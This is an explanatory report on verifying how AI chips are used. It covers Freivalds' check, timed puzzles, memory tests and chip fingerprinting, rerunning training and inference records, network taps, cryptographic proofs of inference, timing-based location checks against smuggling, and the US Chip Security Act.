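AI chips mostly use floating-point numbers, which they round after each step, so the order of additions can affect the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds the resulting 0.8 to 100, it rounds 100.8 to 101.

The two sides of Freivalds' check add up the same products in different orders, so they can differ slightly even when the chip has made no mistake. Monfared and colleagues suggest accepting any difference below a small tolerance, but this lets small errors through. In the *Kernel Contracts* tests, the check caught 48–83% of errors at the tolerance and all errors more than 1.5 times the tolerance.

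*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) makes the check more likely to catch errors by filling r with random numbers from a bell curve instead of 0s and 1s. In exact arithmetic, the chance of missing an error is zero. With rounding, the paper's formula gives an 8% chance of missing a single wrong entry that is off by ten times the tolerance. Five checks reduce this to about three in a million.

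Accepting results within a tolerance is good enough for finding faulty hardware, but it would let an operator cheat on the matrix puzzle. The operator could multiply one pair of matrices correctly, then repeatedly change the last digit of one entry and hash the result again. Each change would still pass the check and give another chance of a winning hash, so a puzzle meant to take 1,024 multiplications would need only one.

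Exact arithmetic fixes this problem. Monfared and colleagues mention doing the puzzle in whole numbers and keeping only the remainders after division by a large prime. The 8-bit integer mode of the matrix units also avoids rounding, but its speed differs more than tenfold between two versions of Blackwell, so the verifier would have to know which version it was timing. The researchers' experiments used 16-bit floating-point inputs, so their puzzle would have to switch to exact arithmetic before anyone used it against a dishonest operator.

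### What the experiments found

Monfared and colleagues ran the hash puzzles on a T4 while it also ran a language model. A model that used 2 gigabytes of memory delayed the answers moderately, and one that used 9 gigabytes delayed them more. The delay functions, also tested on a T4, slowed when other programs competed for the general-purpose cores. On an H100, matrix puzzles took longer when a language model shared the chip, and larger models caused longer delays.

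The memory test gave the clearest result. With 60 gigabytes of test data on an H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's memory than when it was on the GPU. A gap that large should be detectable despite ordinary network delays, and the researchers could still easily tell the two cases apart when they ran the test remotely. When they loaded a model with 72 billion weights, the test data no longer all fit on the GPU, and the delay appeared.

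An operator might try moving the data out between tests. The researchers waited a random time of up to two minutes before each new test, so an operator who moved the data out for the first 12 seconds after every test would have a 10% chance of being caught each time. At about 60 tests an hour, the operator would have about a 0.2% chance of going undetected for an hour.

The researchers also measured what each task cost while language models ran on the chip for ten minutes:

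| Task | Main part loaded | Power | Memory taken | Language model's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzles | General-purpose cores and memory | Higher | Significant | Lower |
| Delay functions | General-purpose cores | Higher | Significant | Lower |
| Matrix puzzles | Matrix units | Higher | Significant | Lower |
| Memory test | GPU memory | Almost unchanged | Most of the chip's memory | Almost unchanged |

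The first three tasks ran continuously, while the memory test ran only occasionally. But the memory test has low overhead only if the operator doesn't need the memory it uses. On an H100 with 80 gigabytes, 60 gigabytes of test data leaves room for a model of at most 10 billion weights at 16 bits each.

Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that they set no formal thresholds and give no false-positive or false-negative rates. As with the classifiers, even a low rate of false alarms could overwhelm a regulator testing many thousands of chips.

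### Which chip answered?

A correct answer on time doesn't show which chip produced it. If a verifier tests 1,000 registered H100s one at a time, the operator could solve every puzzle with a single spare H100 while the other chips train a model. Testing all 1,000 at once would prevent this, because the operator would need 1,000 free chips to answer. The memory test is also harder to cheat, since the verifier can give each chip different data and one spare H100 has room for only one 60-gigabyte set.

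A faster chip could also stand in for a slower one. Based on peak 16-bit rates, a B200 could do an H100's matrix puzzle with less than half of its own capacity and use the rest for other work. Monfared and colleagues try to rule this out with a numerical fingerprint, which uses the same rounding differences that interfere with Freivalds' check.

*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) explains that different GPU models get slightly different totals from the same large multiplication because they divide it into different blocks and so group the additions differently. To take a fingerprint, the chip runs a fixed set of neural-network layers on the same input, arranged in several batch shapes so that the software chooses different kernels. Hashing the small deviations in the results together produces the fingerprint. In the memory test, the chip scrambles the stored data with this fingerprint,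 so a GPU of the wrong model should give a wrong answer or lose time imitating the right one.

Monfared and colleagues describe these deviations as unique to a GPU model, though not to an individual chip, but results from the group that proposed the idea suggest that different models can share them. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) reports that Nvidia's A40, RTX A6000 and RTX 3090 Ti had the same fingerprint when they ran the same software versions, and that the A40's fingerprint changed when the researchers installed newer software. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the deviations in a language model's output to the whole system that runs it, including the software and the GPU. A verifier would have to fix the software versions, and could then trace an answer only to a group of similar GPU models.

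A verifier may be able to identify an individual chip by timing events inside it. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) made the processors within a GPU race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it depends partly on tiny manufacturing differences, so the record of many races can serve as a fingerprint. Each run took 2.9 seconds. Among 24 H200s, the closest match in the records was the right chip 98.8% of the time, and always when they used the better of two runs.

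In their scheme, someone records each chip's fingerprints before sale, with a different random seed for each future test so that the operator can't replay an old answer. Recording enough fingerprints for one test a day over five years would take about 12 hours per chip, at eight runs per seed as in the experiment. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay stable as chips age, heat up or lose power, or that nobody can simulate them. The accuracy figures also cover only chips that were in the records. An unregistered chip would still have a closest match there, so the verifier would need a limit on how much a genuine answer can differ from the recorded fingerprint.

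### What does a busy or full chip prove about its purpose?

A slow answer to a matrix puzzle suggests that something else is using the chip's matrix units, but does not show what it is. Monfared and colleagues used language models to load the chip, but did not test whether training and inference cause different delays.

A puzzle solved on time is more informative, because the verifier chose the matrices and their product has no other use. If a chip solves such puzzles at full speed all month, it can't also have trained a model. This could verify a promise not to use chips for other work, though ten thousand H100s solving puzzles at full power would draw seven megawatts. A lock or a power meter would be cheaper where inspectors have access to the building.

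The verifier must not let the operator choose the matrices. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) describes a puzzle for cryptocurrency mining that uses multiplications the miner already wants to do, including those in AI training. The miner adds random noise to both matrices, multiplies them, hashes the intermediate results and then removes the noise. Because the noise is the product of two thin matrices, removing it takes much less computation than the multiplication, about 1% as much for square matrices with 32,768 rows and thin matrices with a short side of 64.

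With this method, a company could train a model and solve puzzles with the same arithmetic. The solutions could help a verifier estimate the minimum computation the chips did, assuming the paper's conjecture that there is no shortcut is correct. But to show that it stayed below a training threshold, a company has to prove an upper limit on its computation, and it could withhold some of its solutions. The verifier also couldn't tell from the solutions what the computation was for, since multiplying matrices full of zeros takes as much work under the scheme as multiplying a model's weights.

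Cryptocurrency mining is an exception because solving the puzzle is the declared purpose. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a company claiming to mine could prove it with the solutions it finds, and that researchers might develop similar proofs for other work. For AI, the nearest equivalent is rerunning part of the declared job, which the next section covers.

Filling a chip's memory restricts what that chip can run, but it may not stop a large group of chips from training a model together. The 100-billion-weight model from earlier sections needs about 1,600 gigabytes for its weights and the records used to update them. If the test data leaves 20 gigabytes free on each H100, 80 chips together have enough room. Training would also need memory for intermediate results, and splitting the model across so many chips would slow it down, but a company with ten thousand chips could use more than 80.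 To rule this out, the verifier would have to fill nearly all the memory, which would also prevent the chips from serving all but the smallest models.

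## Can declared work be checked by running it again?

Meters, classifiers and timed puzzles leave a verifier unsure what a chip's computation was for. Another approach is for the operator to declare and record every job, and for the verifier to rerun randomly chosen pieces on machines that both sides accept. If a rerun gives the recorded result, the verifier learns which model and data went into that piece, which it can't learn from power readings. A few hundred reruns can expose widespread false records, but they can't rule out undeclared work, so the verifier also has to account for the rest of the chips' time.

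### Retracing a training run

Jia and colleagues proposed checking training this way in 2021, under the name proof-of-learning. The developer saves snapshots of the model's weights during the run and keeps the code and data used between snapshots. As Baker and colleagues describe the method, the verifier picks two neighbouring snapshots at random, repeats the training steps from the first, and checks whether the resulting weights are close to those in the second.

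Saving more snapshots reduces the computation needed for reruns but takes more storage. For the 100-billion-weight model from earlier sections, each snapshot takes 1,600 gigabytes, so 10,000 of them take 16 petabytes. If the training run uses 10^25 FLOP, each segment between snapshots is 10^21 FLOP, and rerunning 300 segments repeats 3% of the run. With ten times as many snapshots, rerunning 300 segments would repeat only 0.3%, but the developer would have to store 160 petabytes.

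The developer has to commit to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will check. It does this by sending the verifier a hash of each record, which fixes the contents without revealing them.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed tying these records to the chips. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. An inspector could retrieve the snapshot and ask for the training record that explains it, so a developer couldn't simply leave a run out of its declaration. The scheme works only if the owner can't alter the firmware, and designs from 2025 and 2026 mostly try to collect evidence outside the chip.

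A matching rerun doesn't prove that the training happened as declared. The record must also be infeasible to produce without doing the declared work. In 2023, Choi and colleagues studied ways to fake such records. A developer could join the records of two different runs, so that every segment except the join is genuine. It could choose the starting weights or the order of the data so that training leads to a model it made some other way. Or it could hide finished weights in the "training data" and write code that copies them into the model.

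Choi and colleagues propose starting weights and a data order that the verifier can confirm are random, which defeats any attack that needs a carefully arranged sequence. They also test whether each snapshot has memorised the data it saw most recently. Against dishonest code, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring every training step to have the form

new weights = old weights + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

where g₁ to gᵢ are the gradients from the steps so far and u is a short, simple function. Code that overwrote the weights directly would not fit. The developer could still hide something in the forward pass, but the verifier could concentrate its checks there.

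Researchers have tested these defences in only a few experiments. The defences are especially hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates data during training and nobody can shuffle that data in advance.

### How many samples are enough?

If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1% false and 300 samples, that is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95.1%. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives the results for other sample sizes:

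| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95.0% |

A sample of 300 records is as informative about a billion records as about a million, because the formula doesn't include the total number of records. But 1% of a large data centre's computing is a lot. If 100,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, 1% of their work is about 10^24 FLOP a month.

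Sampling is also poor at finding rare but important fakes. If a run has 10,000 segments and one false join, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest running tests that need little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

False records may also come in clusters, which can make them harder to catch by sampling. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) considers a company that misreports 0.1% of its model's answers. The verifier reruns 3,200 answers taken from 50 batches, which are groups of requests that the chips process together. This would catch the company with a probability of 96% if the false answers were scattered at random. If the company falsified whole batches, the verifier would have only 50 independent samples, and the probability would fall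 to about 5%. Drawing each answer from a different batch would avoid this.

The reruns would take little compute. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, 3,200 average requests take about 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP, which one chip could complete in less than three hours at the speed above.

Hardware faults can change a result, so a check can fail even when no one has cheated. If one honest record in 1,000 failed this way, a verifier checking 3,000 records a day would see about three such failures. The two sides would need to agree in advance how to investigate them.

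### Why a rerun may not match

Honest work may not repeat exactly because, as the previous section explained, rounding makes a total depend on the order of the additions. A matrix unit always adds in the same order, but how software divides a large multiplication among the units depends on the size of the matrices. When a model is writing answers, that size depends on how many requests the chip is serving. The same question can therefore produce slightly different numbers when the chip is busy than when it is not.

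These differences can grow. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny change can decide which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may be different. A verifier can prevent this by feeding the recorded words back into the model and comparing the probabilities at each step.

The verifier could then accept small differences. DiFR, a method from 2025, uses statistics to judge whether an output is consistent with the declared model. Baker and colleagues report that in some training experiments, random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. But this tolerance leaves room for cheating, as it did with the matrix puzzles. An operator could hide messages in the digits that the verifier ignores, or add an undeclared request to a batch and blame the changed digits on rounding.

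Cankaya found that inference on Nvidia chips is much more repeatable than it looks. With the same GPU model and software, repeated runs gave identical results down to the last bit. The exception was software that let parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finished, which in these tests happened only with certain compressed models. To repeat a result exactly, a verifier needs to know:

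- the GPU model
- the exact weights
- how the operator divided the model among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes while a service is running, and recording it takes one number per step.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor, so the verifier may not need AI chips. For one attention block of a small language model, the program matched all 71 million intermediate values. It also reproduced the model's other main type of block as run on four different Nvidia GPUs.

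An undeclared request changes the batch size and therefore the rounding, so exact reruns might also reveal hidden work, though they can miss it. In Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped affecting the processing of prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and the average prompt in the usage data the paper cites is 5,400 tokens. Different batch sizes also sometimes gave identical results while the model was writing, although this became rarer as the text grew longer.

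Cankaya tested only inference, so whether training can be checked this way remains open. Some common software for the backward pass adds numbers in an unpredictable order, which can change the result from run to run. Repeatable alternatives exist, and Cankaya says frontier developers already prefer them for stability. Also making results independent of batch size used to reduce a chip's throughput by about 20%, but the Chinese company DeepSeek reports very little loss with its own software.

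### Rerunning without a shared chip

A developer won't want to hand its weights and customers' data to a rival government, and the rival won't believe a rerun on the developer's own machines. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, proposes a way around this:

1. The prover groups its AI servers into closed units of perhaps a few hundred chips. All traffic in and out passes through network taps, simple devices that read the data on a cable.
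2. The taps hash the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes. The prover keeps the traffic and a list of what it contains.
3. The verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover has to produce the traffic behind them.
4. This traffic goes to an isolated room at the prover's site with at least three small clusters, one each for the prover, the verifier and a third party. Each cluster checks the hashes, reruns the declared work and tests whether it followed the rules, for example by using an approved model.
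5. If the clusters agree, a minimal result leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

The prover can make sure the verifier's tap sends only hashes. A glass splitter copies the tap's output to the prover, which computes the same hashes and compares them. The prover then retransmits the signal with its own equipment to remove anything hidden in its timing or light. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that the hashes are unchanged.

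Each side can run the heavy arithmetic on AI chips it doesn't trust. It gives the chips the inputs but withholds the result the prover claimed, so a sabotaged chip couldn't copy that result to make a false claim pass. It then compares the chips' output with the claimed result on a simple processor of its own.

The working paper concludes that the two sides need no mutually trusted chips. That seems right for the reruns, but the system still requires a good deal of trust in other things. Each side needs its own processors that the other can't subvert. Both have to inspect the splitters and cables, and cameras or guards have to watch the equipment. The design is still a draft, and the paper leaves open how to install and power the devices securely.

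The taps are useful only if data can't get around them, for example by radio or through the power cables. According to the paper, keeping such channels below a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At 1,000 bits per second, smuggling out a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights would take about 50 years. But the same channel could carry about 30 tokens of text per second, enough to send answers to an undeclared user. The taps would therefore be more effective against secret training than against small amounts of secret inference.

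Declared training is harder to monitor with taps because the chips exchange results across the whole cluster. Either the closed unit must be as large as the cluster, or the taps must handle the much faster links inside the cluster. A tap reading 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so Baker and colleagues expect taps on such links to store only random samples. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the idea of hashing all of a data centre's traffic, but does not cover undeclared data centres, which a later section discusses.

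### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues rely on six kinds of evidence instead of a single system. They call these layers, and each could in principle verify compliance by itself:

- security features in the AI chips, which sign records of their work
- network taps
- outside sensors such as power meters, combined with reruns
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
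- national intelligence

MIRI's design combines the taps with the reruns and does not rely on security features in the AI chips. Baker and colleagues also consider those features too easy to get around for now. By their figures, replacing four million H100s because of flawed security would cost $120 billion.

The proposals differ more over the monitoring devices. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet one open design and inspect sample devices. MIRI's working paper describes this as close to hopeless for complex electronics, because arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build shared trusted devices and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Giving each side its own hardware seems more practical for rival governments, while a single vetted design might be enough for a domestic regulator.

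The layers that depend on people need much less new technology, so they could start sooner. They might also catch what a rerun misses, since large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, some of whom would have to help fake the records. How well this works depends on how many people know about the deception and how loyal they are.

### Accounting for the rest of the time

Even if every sampled record passes, the chips may have done other work that the operator never declared. Compute accounting, from the section on power draw, tries to rule this out. In Baker and colleagues' simplest version, the verifier compares the chips' active hours with

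chip-hours explained = declared model FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90% of peak speed, and this uncertainty is the method's weak point.

Suppose 10,000 H100s are active for 30 days, a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. The developer declares a training run of 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP and a chat service that performed 1.3 × 10^24. If training reached 40% of peak speed and the service 10%, each took half of the chip-hours and nothing is missing. But the developer may have written more efficient software than it admits and used the time it saved for secret training:

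| True utilisation in training | True utilisation in the service | Chip-hours left over | Secret training possible, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.7 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 20% | 1.8 million | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 20% | 2.5 million | 4.5 × 10^24 |

The last column assumes the secret training is as efficient as the declared training. In the bottom row, the secret run is nearly as large as the declared one, and three months at that rate would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Reruns wouldn't reveal the secret training, because all the declared work is genuine.

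If the verifier assumed the higher utilisation from the start, an honest developer that reached only 40% and 10% would be unable to explain 2.5 million chip-hours, over a third of the total. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best utilisation achievable in practice for each kind of job and helping honest developers reach it.

Power readings could narrow the gap, but they are least informative for chips that are only partly busy. The declared work in this example averages 25% of peak speed. Under the formula that Kimpson and colleagues derived for a single A100, an operator running a chip at that level could hide extra work equal to as much as 79% of its 16-bit capacity from a verifier who knows only the power draw and the declared number format. If declared work filled 90% of the chip's capacity, the limit would be 20%, because little time would be left for anything else. An agreement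 might therefore require operators to keep their chips either almost fully occupied with checked work or switched off.

The verifier could also check that each chip's physical signals match those expected from its declared job. Kimpson's test with a current probe comes close to this. When the recordings of declared work left out idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time.

Finally, an operator could exaggerate its declared work to fill the gap. It could declare the same job twice, submit code containing calculations that it never ran, or declare answers from a model whose output it can predict with little computation. Checking for duplicates and asking for intermediate results would help catch the duplicated jobs and predicted answers. Baker and colleagues consider the skipped calculations the hardest to catch.

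### Can a mathematical proof replace the rerun?

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing private inputs such as a model's weights. The verifier checks the proof on its own computer, so it needs neither the data nor an isolated room. MIRI's working paper describes such proofs as a second option in case they become practical.

Cryptographic proofs are already practical for checking samples of inference. zkLLM (2024) took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a proof for 4,096 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights that took 92.5 seconds on one Blackwell GPU and cost 6.4 cents. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as producing the tokens takes, so proving every answer would be far too expensive. But 300 such proofs would take the GPU less than eight hours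 and cost about $19.

The MIRI paper calculates that even at zkLLM's speed, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day for a fleet of 200,000. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the fleet's requests broke the rules.

Sable is not zero-knowledge, however, because each proof reveals a little about the weights. About 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model, and at 3,000 proofs a day, reaching that number would take about a week. Solberg intends the current version for models with public weights. FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg compares with Sable, does hide the weights. On one H100, it has proved inference at about 111 tokens per second for a model that uses about 16 billion of its 400.7 billion weights for each token. But it works on passages of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof checks only one token of output.

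Both systems replace the model's floating-point arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, and the company would have to serve customers the whole-number version. In Solberg's main test, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. On two other models, the whole-number version's scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed within two percentage points of the original's. Nobody has yet shown how to imitate a GPU's exact rounding efficiently inside a proof.

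*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the computation needed by checking less. The prover commits to all the model's intermediate values and then reveals only those along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof on a model with 7 billion weights. But the proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and it reveals some of the weights.

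Proofs for training are much further behind. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is harder to prove because it takes far longer, often involves randomness, and builds each step on the one before. The proof of training's outcome in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 130.6 seconds for a 512-token challenge on a model with 13 billion weights. A training run of 17 trillion tokens contains about 33 billion passages of that length, so proving all of them at that speed would take one GPU more than 130,000 years. For now, rerunning sampled segments is more realistic for large training runs.

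## Can a chip show where it is and what it is connected to?

Rerunning declared work shows what some chips computed, but American export officials have more basic questions, such as whether a chip licensed for Malaysia is still there. A chip can help answer this by quickly signing and returning a message. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be. This can rule out a distant country, but it gives no evidence of what the chip is doing. Showing which other chips it works with is harder.

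### Why location matters

Smuggling is the main reason for interest in chip location. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025), Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the usual smuggling route. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally. Someone then relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

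Estimates of the total are rough. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, puts it at 140,000 chips in 2024, worth $5–7 billion. If all were H100s, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks at the speed used in earlier examples. The nonprofit C4ADS traced only $13.4 million of Nvidia GPUs along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion in purchases to a Singapore company, which is under investigation and denies wrongdoing. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

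### Timing a signed reply

The leading proposal uses landmarks, which are servers in known places:

1. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and records how long the round trip took.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 km, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Every extra millisecond, including any time the chip spends producing the signature, adds 100 km to this limit.

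*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), published by IAPS, gives the example of a chip sold to a Japanese company when the nearest landmark is in Osaka. If the chip is in a Tokyo data centre, a signal takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka. China lies outside that circle, so the chip passes. If the company has resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds, which only puts the chip within 4,848 km of Osaka. This doesn't show whether the chip is in China or Japan, but it would give an official a reason to investigate.

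GPS would be more precise, but its signals often don't reach inside a data centre, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. An internet address is also weak evidence of location, because an operator can route its traffic through another country.

### What network delay does to precision

Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so a signal in a direct cable would need about 7 milliseconds, not 24. The rest of the delay comes from detours and waiting in network equipment. Brass and Aarne describe a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. They also found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. A round trip of 356 milliseconds puts an upper limit of 35,600 km on the distance, which rules out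 nowhere on Earth because no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart.

Delay can therefore only make a chip look farther away than it is. To clear honest chips, a verifier needs well-connected landmarks close to them. To tell whether a chip is in Gdansk, Poland, or about 100 km away in Kaliningrad, Russia, the verifier would need a landmark in Gdansk and a round trip of less than a millisecond.

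Some methods estimate location more precisely by combining several landmarks and assuming typical internet delays. With many well-placed landmarks, the best have a median error below 10 km. But an operator can break that assumption by leasing dark fibre, a private cable that avoids the internet's usual detours. Brass and Aarne estimate that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. The simple distance limit still holds, because light travels no faster in a private cable of ordinary fibre.

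A radio or laser link could beat the limit, since its signals cover about 300 km per millisecond. The verifier could instead base the calculation on that speed, which no link can exceed. But the circle for the Tokyo chip would grow from 933 to 1,400 km, large enough to include Shanghai. Brass and Aarne think a rule this strict might fail to clear more than half of the chips that are where they should be.

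A skilled operator could instead copy the chip's private key to a computer in a permitted country and have that computer respond in the chip's place. Tee and Happel developed their fingerprinting method, which identifies a GPU by its manufacturing differences, to avoid relying on a key. However, one run takes 2.9 seconds. If a landmark timed the whole run, a 1% variation in the run time would change the limit on the chip's distance from the landmark by 2,900 km.

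### What landmarks cost

Brass and Aarne expect that several dozen ordinary servers could check worldwide that chips are not in restricted countries. They tentatively estimate that each server would cost $1,500–3,000 to set up and $2,000–6,500 a year to run, so fifty servers would cost at most $150,000 to set up and $325,000 a year to run. They estimate that the whole system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

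A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, is much higher, at $2.5–12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers near major data centres, each costing about $25,000 a year. A demonstration with H100s used servers from Google's cloud, so a verifier might be able to rent most of its landmarks. Even the highest annual figure would buy only about 420 H100s at $30,000 each, so cost is a weak objection to the landmarks themselves.

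### What a reply leaves out

A quick reply limits where the chip could have been at that moment. It doesn't show whether the chip was training a model, serving users or sitting idle, or who was using it. A chip in Tokyo could pass every check while a company in Shanghai rented it over the internet, which is why the United States needed a separate rule on remote access.

A smuggler can also avoid a timing check by never letting the chip contact a landmark, if nobody expects a reply from it. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that timing gives little visibility while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, before installation. The verifier therefore needs a register of who bought each chip, and buyers must be required to connect their chips by a certain date, so that a missing reply leads to an inspection. The IAPS paper suggests using timing as the first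 check and following up anomalies by video or in person. Video is cheaper than a visit, but an operator could stage it or generate it with AI.

### What Nvidia has deployed

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, the telemetry service described in the section on attestation, also tracks location. The software was optional when Nvidia introduced it in December 2025. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, concluded that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling, since an operator could decline to use it.

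Nvidia has since made the tool compulsory for some customers. It first reportedly required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. Its broader requirement of 30 November 2026 covers some specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool will verify which chips a provider has and where they are, for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery.

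According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not explain exactly how it would check locations during an audit. Tom's Hardware had earlier reported that the software estimates location from telemetry and network delay. Nvidia has also not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

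By Nvidia's own count, the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. This figure measures how widely customers have installed it, not how well it detects diversion, and is smaller than the estimated number of chips smuggled to China in 2024 alone.

Outsiders can check some of Nvidia's claims. The company has published the code of the program that runs on customers' servers, so anyone can see what it collects (Nvidia, *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*, 2026). The separate demonstration on H100s supports the basic idea of timing a signed reply. Neither the code nor the demonstration would show whether Fleet Intelligence could catch a customer that altered its readings or enrolled only some of its chips.

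Coverage also differs between chip generations. Fleet Intelligence works on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin, but TecnoAndroid describes its cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Rubin. Vendors at a market in Shenzhen have openly sold the H100, which is a Hopper chip.

### The Chip Security Act

The *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in May, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export.

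Two months later, a revised draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to a year and gave exporters several ways to comply, including timing replies from a landmark server, regular inspections, and certificates from an American company that controls the chips. Licence holders would have to tell the government if they had credible information that someone had moved, diverted or tampered with a chip. Under the draft, the Act could not be read to require kill switches or location hardware on the chip.

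The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed adding to the annual defence bill a version of the Act that would start with a government assessment of the possible mechanisms. The Senate included the Act in its own defence bill.

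On 3 December Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to include the Act in the final package. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Congress still has to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century. According to Eastland, the Act requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips sent abroad. It could therefore become law without requiring every chip to respond to a landmark server.

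The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would cost the government $12 million between 2026 and 2031, to pay for ten more staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security. The staff would do work such as writing regulations and processing licences. The estimate doesn't include what chip companies would spend on tracking.

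The sponsors mainly argue that the United States should know its chips are not reaching the Chinese military. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga presents the bill as a way to spread good security practice and encourage new technology. The 2025 draft also tries to appeal to exporters by arguing that officials could approve larger shipments to more countries if they could detect smuggling more easily.

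The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, wanted a technical feasibility review before any legislation. In a July 2025 letter to the House committee, it and another trade group, TechNet, called the tracking requirements "burdensome". It has also warned that the mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted by a former congressman in his Townhall column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He compares the bill with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts, and he argues that chip buyers could also turn elsewhere. As evidence, he cites Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

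The risk in the comparison with satellites is real, but the Huawei figure is weak evidence of it. Those shipments were within China, where American rules already restrict Nvidia's best chips, so they don't show that buyers elsewhere would reject a chip because it can report its location. The claim that tracking is infeasible also looks weaker now that Nvidia requires it of some customers, though tracking a cooperative customer is much easier than tracking a smuggler.

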